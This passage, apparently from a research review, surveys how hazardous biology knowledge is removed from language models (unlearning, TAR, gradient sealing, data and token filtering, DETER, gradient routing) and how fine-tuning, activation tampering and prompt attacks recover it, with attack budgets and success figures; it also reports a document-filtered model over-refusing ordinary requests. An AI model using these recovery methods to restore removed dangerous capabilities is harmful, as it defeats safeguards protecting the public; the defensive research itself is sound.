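For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even complete removal would give a recovery rate above zero, because the model could still guess. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, complete removal would lower its score to 25%, a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which restores about four-fifths of the original lead over guessing. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

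Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored less deeply, which would make them easier to unlearn. This is a reason to give less weight to NPO's success on TOFU, where facts about invented authors are also taught by fine-tuning, although Deeb and Roger tried only one such set of facts.

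A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that a method had removed the recipes. If it had hidden each one in a different part of the network, uncovering eight might not uncover the other two.

Other relearning tests needed even less data. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on ten passages from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU and 52.7% for NPO. A model trained only to refuse, using DPO, reached 57.0%, so RMU was no more durable than refusal training. Another attack raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%, level with the original model, by altering its internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights.

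Che and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama 3 8B, limiting each fine-tuning attack to 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy as a percentage for four of them, with the result of the most successful attack of each type. Tampering here includes changes to the model's internal activity as well as its weights.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
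|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

A single fine-tuning step raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood the fine-tuning, and the last column shows the tradeoff.

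### Training against simulated attacks

TAR stands for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeat the following cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now predicts text on that subject, and work out which change to its weights would leave it less certain.
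3. Apply that change to the original model, together with a retain term that protects its other abilities, and discard the copy.

The measure used in the second step affected how long the protection lasted. When the researchers rewarded wrong predictions, the model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty eventually blocked the attacker throughout the 64-step run.

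TAR was tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio afterwards averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. The 35.2% is an average over all the attacks, so it doesn't show how well the strongest one worked. TAR held less reliably against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and takes less compute than changing them all. It also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three WMDP domains.

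In Che and colleagues' later test, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's score by more than 10 points. But the model often struggled to write fluently, so they judged its robustness unremarkable. They also cite work by Qi and colleagues from the same period, which found that attackers could easily undo defences designed to resist tampering.

More recent methods build on explanations of why relearning is so quick. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research showing that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. The proposed remedy is to train against the worst small change an attacker could make. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes quick relearning to the directions in which unlearning changes the model's representations. Most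 methods change them along the few directions that account for most of the variation, and relearning easily reverses those changes. A method that also changes them along the minor directions kept accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions markedly lower after an attack.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports one of the year's largest gains. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, Zephyr-7B treated with NPO alone answered 63% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, about the same as the original model. With the paper's method added, it answered 36% correctly. But anyone who has downloaded a model and wants the knowledge back could train on far more than 60 samples.

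### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

If the knowledge survives because the old weights survive, a developer can start again with new ones. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that the old weights are the problem. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the subject to forget, and an ideal model on only the English for comparison. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the ideal model's, and trained a third model from random weights to copy the ideal model's outputs.

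All three models now behaved alike. But when each was fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two. The model that started from random weights took about as long as the ideal one. The formerly bilingual model's weights still held knowledge of Korean, even though its outputs matched the others' perfectly.

In practice developers have no ideal model to copy, so they use an unlearned model as the teacher. The student trains on ordinary pretraining text, which nobody has to sort, and learns to match the teacher's predictions instead of the text. If the leaked memo is in that text, the student learns whatever the teacher predicts in place of "treacle".

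Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0 the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. If the original training run cost $50 million, the method would cost $30 million to $40 million, which removes most of unlearning's appeal. The saving in labour is larger, because the developer needs to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Developers also often distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, and in those cases applying unlearning to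 the teacher first adds little to the cost.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task, which used WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Distillation made unlearning harder to reverse in seven kinds of attack, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance of resistance and usefulness. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since their distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They may be right, but so far the evidence that distillation can match filtering comes from very small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication and division.

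### Gradient sealing

The methods so far try to remove knowledge the model already has. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also try to stop a published model from learning a forbidden subject later, even one it never knew. Fine-tuning changes weights in proportion to gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would improve the predictions. If the gradients for a subject are close to zero, fine-tuning on it should have little effect.

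The method uses the gates inside a network's layers, which control how much of a signal passes through. In Llama and Qwen models, a gate with input u outputs u × σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function also used in DPO. The gradient through the gate is proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 0.5 at u = 0 but about −0.0004 at u = −10. Training therefore barely changes a gate whose input is very negative.

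To find the relevant gates, Li, Wang and colleagues briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject and note which gates' inputs rise most. They then discard the copy and train the original model with an ordinary unlearning loss plus a penalty of max(0, u − τ)² on each chosen gate, where u is the gate's input and τ is a negative threshold. The penalty is zero once u is below τ.

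The seal was partial. In one model, the average slope of the chosen gates fell by only about 23% on forbidden text that the defender hadn't used, and by 11% on ordinary text.

For the WMDP test, the attack on Zephyr-7B ran for 150 updates of 16 examples each, or 2,400 examples. After 125 updates, the sealed model scored 34.13% on WMDP-Bio and an undefended model scored 65.36%. But the RMU model scored 34.83%, and a gap of 0.7 points on 1,273 questions could easily be luck. RMU's good result is also suspicious, because Łucki and colleagues undid RMU on the same base model with ten examples. The most likely explanation is that this attack, which used a single training setting, was too mild to tell strong defences from weak ones. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, it would have used only 2.4 million tokens, less than 1% of the most that O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models.

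Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning about TOFU authors they had never seen, using attacks that went through the data ten times. The extraction score measures how readily a model reproduces the facts. On the smallest Llama model, sealing lowered the highest score an attacker could reach without ruining the model from 50.08 to 27.87. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, it lowered that score only from 98.53 to 98.39 when the attacker's text differed from the defender's. An attacker will nearly always have different text, so sealing doesn't yet do much to protect even a model of that modest size.

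### Where unlearning still helps

Unlearning works better when the attacker can only send prompts. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the best prompt attack raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by only 2 points for the circuit-broken model and 8 points for the RMU model, while tampering raised it by 40 and 31 points.

These figures depend on how hard the attackers try. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts against an unlearned model for over seven hours without success, though the same search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. Łucki and colleagues later adapted this kind of search to unlearning and reached 53.9% against RMU. They had access to the model's weights, which users of a closed model don't. But if a company hosts an unlearned model whose weights are public, an attacker can prepare prompts on a downloaded copy and then use them on the hosted one.

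A developer can use relearning tests to prepare for prompt attacks that nobody has found yet. For 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues examined, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The same was true for 60 of the models when the comparison was with unpublished prompt attacks from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The amount of knowledge that a short fine-tuning run recovers is therefore a conservative, though not certain, estimate of how much prompts could extract.

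Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models. The public would get the unlearned model, while approved users such as virologists and security professionals, who most need the knowledge that unlearning removes, would get the full one. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, Li and colleagues suggest that the host unlearn the subject again before putting the model into service, which is possible only while the host keeps the weights.

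## Filtering the training data

A developer who filters the training data removes the memo and the baker's posts before pretraining. The model never reads the recipe, so there should be nothing to suppress or unlearn. The hard part is finding that text among hundreds of millions of documents. If the filter misses too much, the model still learns the recipe, and if it removes too much, the model also fails to learn harmless things about baking.

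### A filtering pipeline

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Its first stage is a blocklist. A language model read 15,231 papers on the subject and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing. The researchers then discarded terms that were irrelevant to biological risk or too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Any document containing at least two of these terms goes to a second stage. Searching for words takes little compute, and it cleared about 92% of the documents without the second stage.

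A blocklist for the biscuit recipe might include "black treacle" and "ginger biscuit". It would catch the memo and the baker's posts, but also many harmless recipes. The second stage uses a classifier to keep those harmless recipes in the training data. The classifier is a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It splits each document into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk belongs to the forbidden subject. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter discards the whole document, so even a 2% probability is enough. With the threshold at 0.5, the two stages removed under 1% of pretraining documents.

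Most of the text removed by filtering is scientific, so filtering also lowers the share of scientific text in what remains. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had approved, which kept that share about the same. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so a filtered model didn't do worse simply because it was trained on less text. Building and running the full pipeline added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

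They compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of the training but adds the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which include extra scientific papers and practice questions. In that final stage, the weak filter removed 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

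Both versions catch a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the blocklist found 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was on target. A random sample of what the weak filter removed includes a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect code from copying. It also includes medical research, such as a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and they expect that better classifiers would make fewer of these mistakes.

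### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The table gives the models' scores in percent. The two WMDP-Bio columns use the stricter versions of the test, which limit shortcuts. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
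|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought the models down to chance only when they couldn't see the options side by side. In ordinary multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the model trained with the weak filter scored 9 points above. Those remaining 9 points may come from general biology that the filter left in, or from shortcuts that remained in the test after it was cleaned. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the filtered model scored lower because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions. When they fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 harmless ones, both gained about 2 points.

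Filtering hardly changed general knowledge. The weak filter's higher average score is probably not a real benefit, because it comes mostly from one reading test, and the unfiltered model's score on that test differs by almost 5 points between two parts of the paper.

It is harder to tell from these results how much filtering weakens a model's knowledge of nearby science. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that measure because the questions overlap too much with WMDP. A vaccine researcher would notice gaps in virology long before gaps in school biology, so the figures are little evidence of what specialists would lose.

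The unfiltered model was also weak. When answers were scored separately, it was only 11 points above chance, while the best open model of similar size that O'Brien and colleagues tested was 25 points above. A filter that brings the weaker model down to chance may not do the same to a stronger one. Testing this is expensive because every filter needs its own training run, and a $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining for this project alone.

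### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their models the dangerous biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about it. Training made two passes through the papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the researchers repeated the attack four times with two kinds of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted the attack much better than an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

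A second test, which used harmless text from Wikipedia, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores unchanged. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and only hidden in the circuit-broken ones.

Combining the two methods helped against some attacks, including prompts containing example questions with answers. Filtering alone does not stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone pastes into its input.

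O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models falsehoods instead of only keeping them ignorant. They had another model rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the last part of training. The false papers seemed to slow the fine-tuning attacks slightly on multiple-choice questions, but in other tests they often raised scores on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that even the false papers taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

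The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone able to fine-tune for a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main difficulty will be getting good training text, because the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. That is plausible for an amateur. It is less reassuring for a state laboratory that already has the material, though such a laboratory also needs the model less.

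### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

At about the same time, Anthropic tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its own training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, first compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means catching every harmful document and flagging no harmless ones. They chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94, because running Claude over all the training text would have been too expensive.

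Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude as a second check on the smaller model's choices. Models trained on this data answered hazardous questions slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because the artificial test documents were too unlike real web pages. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its score on a labelled test set, and has to train models on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

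With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The published headline is a 33% reduction, which counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

lead without filtering = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7

lead with filtering = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8

reduction = 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

This calculation is fair, but both scores are only slightly above chance. A model that knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 33.7%, and one that knew 8% would score about 30.8%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be from about 25% to 41%. The same calculation on the full WMDP-Bio test gives a 46% reduction for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, which lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%.

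Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or science at the chosen threshold. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in harmless chemistry and biology. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

### Filtering single tokens

These filters keep or discard whole documents. If a long history of baking mentions the treacle once, the developer must either leave the secret in or lose the entire history. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removes only the offending words. One of their reasons is that a model can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

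Their models have between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a related subject. To label the training tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these, or if it activates one and is next to a medical token. The second rule lets the labels cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter". Labelling all the data this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels.

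Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never receives it. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, filtering by token lowered performance in biology less than filtering by document did, for the same drop in medical performance.

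Their headline figure is a slowdown in training:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

This is the compute ratio turned upside down. For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, against about 30 for document filtering. In other words, the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model that had used one seven-thousandth of the computing. The number is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing grows. Suppose that ten times the computing cuts the loss by 10%. A factor of 7,000 is 3.85 tenfold steps:

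0.9^3.85 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's loss would then be about 1.5 times that of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. That is a large gap for a language model, but far less than 7,000-fold. On the same assumption, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17% higher.

Tests of medical knowledge gave similar results. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers to health questions were mostly wrong or incoherent, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Outside medicine, only biology scores dropped, and only slightly. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger models.

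The results for resistance to fine-tuning were far less dramatic. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for document filtering over circuit breaking.

### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

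Lee, Han and Yun argued that a model refuses more precisely when it knows what it is refusing. If so, filtering would make a model harder to control on the subject the developer worries about. Rathi and Radford tested a version of this idea by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't.

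That explanation also implies a limit. A filtered model can learn to avoid a whole subject, but there is no evidence yet that it can refuse the dangerous part and answer the rest. The filtered models' internal activity separated neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed, less well than the unfiltered model's did. The ordinary requests in the refusal test were not about biology, so they were easy to tell apart from health questions. Lee, Han and Yun were concerned with harmless virology, which is much closer to the hazardous kind.

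### Adding suppression during pretraining

Filtering throws the forbidden text away, but a developer could also use that text to train the model to be worse at predicting it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does this during pretraining. It, too, uses medicine as the forbidden subject, and it filters out the most medical documents, which total 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

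Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps seem to repair most of the damage to other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi tried six alternatives, several of them gentler, on their smallest model, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

The method keeps separate running averages of recent gradients for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. Training software uses these averages to decide how far to move each weight. When both kinds of step shared the same averages, the model appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge, but an attack reversed most of the extra loss within its first few steps. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

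To attack each model, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned it on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table gives the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The last column shows how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one, before the attack, at predicting the right answers to biology questions.

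| Method | PubMed tokens to recover (millions) | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 | 0.59 |

DETER resisted about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and harmed performance in biology only slightly more. Its advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the advantage seems to grow with model size. However, Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model and ran the pretraining only once at each size, so the exact trend is uncertain.

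In absolute terms, all of these numbers are tiny. The 1.03-billion-parameter models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens:

2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

By this measure, an attacker could undo the best of these defences with one ten-thousandth of the original training text. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method they tested failed within their attack budget. The gain lasted longer on medical questions. After an attack of 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, the DETER model still answered them worse than the model with document filtering alone, though by then token filtering was level with DETER.

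### Why two tests of filtering disagree

O'Brien and colleagues tested document filtering by attacking it with 305 million tokens, and they concluded that it was durable. Glarou and Jaggi undid it with 100,000 tokens, about 3,000 times fewer, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Biology close to weapons work | Medicine |
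| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text | 550 billion tokens | About 20.6 billion tokens |
| Measure | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Loss on unseen PubMed papers |
| End of the attack | A fixed budget of about 10,000 steps | The point where loss matches the unfiltered model's |

The measure probably matters most. O'Brien and colleagues' 24,453 papers averaged about 6,200 tokens each, so 100,000 tokens is the equivalent of 16 papers. A model can't learn medicine from 16 papers, but it can learn a lot about how medical papers are written, including their headings, abbreviations and stock phrases, which lowers its loss on the next paper. The unfiltered model that set the target had learned medicine from educational web pages, so it had little practice with the style of journals either. Familiarity with that style helps less on a quiz, because the model still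 has to know the answer.

This account fits an earlier result from Shilov and colleagues, who filtered biology out of Wikipedia. They also measured recovery by loss, yet recovery took about 92 million tokens. Their test articles came from the same encyclopedia as the training text, so teaching the model the style would not have helped an attacker. They also used 260,000 tokens in every fine-tuning step, more than Glarou and Jaggi needed for the whole attack. Glarou and Jaggi chose the settings that reached the target in the fewest tokens for each model, so their attack used tokens far more efficiently. Token counts from different papers are therefore a poor way to compare defences.

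The subject probably matters too. Medicine turns up all over the web, in news stories, recipes and advice columns, so much of it must survive even a filter that removes a fifth of the text. Knowledge close to weapons work is mostly in specialist papers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for this kind of precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, than for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. When they tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained without toxic text, the filtering gave little protection against fine-tuning.

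Model size is a weaker explanation. A small, briefly trained model knows little medicine, so it takes little fine-tuning to reach that level. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens to recover, as a share of their pretraining, so size alone should have made O'Brien and colleagues' models easier to attack.

The two results are compatible if fine-tuning restores a model's fluency in a subject quickly but its knowledge of the facts slowly. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so anyone could test this by measuring the models' loss during the same attack. Until someone does, the safest interpretation is that document filtering delays an attacker who needs specialised facts by at least a few hundred million tokens of fine-tuning, but does little to stop a model from becoming fluent in the field.

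### The cost to science

Anthropic has looked at filtering and decided to rely on other methods. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, explained why on X in 2026. Wei granted that filtering is appealing because nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if the model doesn't know the material. But when Anthropic removed only information directly about chemical and biological weapons, this had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful for science, and that it wasn't clear the lower risk would justify that loss.

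Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at doing their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen a hosted model's inputs and outputs, partly because it can update them when a new attack appears. Wei did not rule out filtering for other risks, where the dangerous material has few legitimate uses.

Anthropic's documents on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, are consistent with this preference. In the model's system card, a public report on its training and testing, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but doesn't identify the subjects the classifiers looked for. O'Brien and colleagues list the card among several public mentions by developers of filtering for harmful content, and note that none gives precise details of what the developers removed or how well the filtering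 worked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections against weapons misuse that came with the release. The plan relies on classifiers, monitoring, vetted access, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and rapid fixes, but doesn't include filtering the training data. Anthropic describes its data filtering for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms.

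Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to count strongly against filtering. He asked how far dangerous abilities fell compared with ordinary scientific ones, and whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful. He also asked whether Anthropic had tested the models with textbook quizzes or with realistic tasks, and whether it had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

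To try to restore benign knowledge lost through filtering, a developer can train the filtered model further on safe material or replace the removed text with related harmless text. O'Brien reported that training on extra general biology made up for most of this loss in *Deep Ignorance*, and called the choice of replacement text a subtle but important setting.

The published evidence gives some support to both Wei and O'Brien. Chen and colleagues' filter moved the hazard score by only 2.9 points, and filtering harder hurt performance in harmless chemistry and biology first, much as Wei described. O'Brien can point to a larger drop in hazardous knowledge with little effect on college biology. But that comparison leaves out virology, where safety and science conflict most, and none of these experiments tested a model as capable as the ones Anthropic sells. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't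 tell whether Anthropic found a real limit or stopped early.

They were also thinking about different kinds of release. Wei was choosing protections for a model that stays on Anthropic's servers, where classifiers work. O'Brien studied models that anyone can download, where an attacker can switch off the classifiers and a gap in the model's knowledge is one of the few obstacles left.

For hosted models, O'Brien suggested a way to avoid much of the conflict. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions. Nearly everyone would use the first, which might be good enough for work up to the start of a doctorate. The second would be trained further on the text that the filter had removed, and only registered users such as biologists would have access to it. This plan makes use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still learn the subject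 through fine-tuning. The drawback is that the developer would have a second large model to train, maintain and protect from theft.

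## Storing dangerous knowledge in removable modules

O'Brien's plan gives registered users a separate model, but a removable module could serve the same purpose within a single model. During pretraining, the developer makes the model store what it learns about the biscuit recipe in a small, known group of weights. The company's bakers can ask about the treacle while those weights are switched on. If the developer deletes them, the model should behave almost as if it had never read the memo.

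### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any batch of text can change every weight, so nobody controls where a fact is stored. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, in which the developer labels text on a sensitive subject and lets it change only certain weights.

Shilov and colleagues built a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Training followed three rules:

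1. On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
2. On text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network has to manage without them.
3. On unlabelled text, every weight is on and every weight can change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The 2024 version blocked the gradients earlier, inside the network. This distorted the updates to weights that were meant to keep learning, and it let some biology knowledge into weights that would not be zeroed later. On the same Wikipedia task, the fully trained 2024 version performed about as well as a filtered model one fifth of the way through training.

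The table shows what percentage of an ordinary model's training compute would have been enough to match each method. A low figure is good for biology and bad for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, reserved weights deleted | 1 | 62 | 95 |
| Filtering out biology | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Filtering out biology and its neighbours | 4 | 33 | 115 |

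SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter. The filtered models score above 100 on general knowledge because they spent the freed training steps on general articles. Undoing SGTM took 92 million biology tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for the broad filter. Part of this resistance to relearning may come from SGTM's slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a biology-filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at a similar pace in the later stages.

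A bigger problem for access control is that the SGTM model was weak in biology even before deletion, and that is the version approved users would get. It knew only as much biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Letting biology text change a few more of the shared weights improved the model's biology considerably, and deletion still removed most of that knowledge.

### How GRAM works

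GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, handles several subjects at once and lets the developer choose how strictly to separate them. Roland and colleagues give each MLP layer a large core and one small module per dual-use subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer for one token, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose one number in the output makes "treacle" more probable. The core contributes 0.2 to it, a biscuit module 1.5 and a virology module 0.1. With the biscuit module on and the virology module off, the total is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. With both modules off, it is 0.2.

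During training, the label on each batch determines which parts of the model are on and which can change. The shares below are from the largest four-subject test in which Roland and colleagues compared all their methods. The core here includes everything the modules have in common, such as the attention heads.

| Batch | Share of such batches | Parts that are on | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
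| General text | 80% | Core | Core |
| General text | 20% | Core and one random module | Both |
| Dual-use text | 50% | Core and the matching module | Both |
| Dual-use text | 50% | Core and the matching module | Module only |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes the strictest setting, in which the general weights are frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text. Roland and colleagues tested settings from never to always updating those weights, using children's stories in which four topics stood in for dual-use subjects. When the general weights never learned from those topics, a topic had a compute ratio of 0.88 with its module on and 0.69 with it off, compared with 1.04 and 0.89 when they always did. Letting the general weights learn from the topics therefore gives approved users a better model but leaves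 more knowledge behind after a module is deleted.

Switching on random modules during training on general text reduces how much a module disrupts the core on such text. Without this step, a module has never processed ordinary text, and switching it on lowered the core's score on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. If a random module is always on during this training, the core comes to depend on having one, and its score drops to 0.79 when all the modules are off. Switching one on only some of the time gave scores of about 0.93 with or without a module.

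After training, the developer can change what the model knows without training it again. The server sets a module's m to 0 for ordinary users and 1 for approved ones, or the developer deletes the module's weights. Four modules can each be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Roland and colleagues prompted the story model with an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his house. The model wrote about a small alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and about Samuel seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

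The method also worked when the researchers increased the number of topics from 4 to 20. Scores stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics. Scores on removed topics were between 0.65 and 0.74, rising slightly as the same amount of text was spread across more topics.

### The test on dual-use subjects

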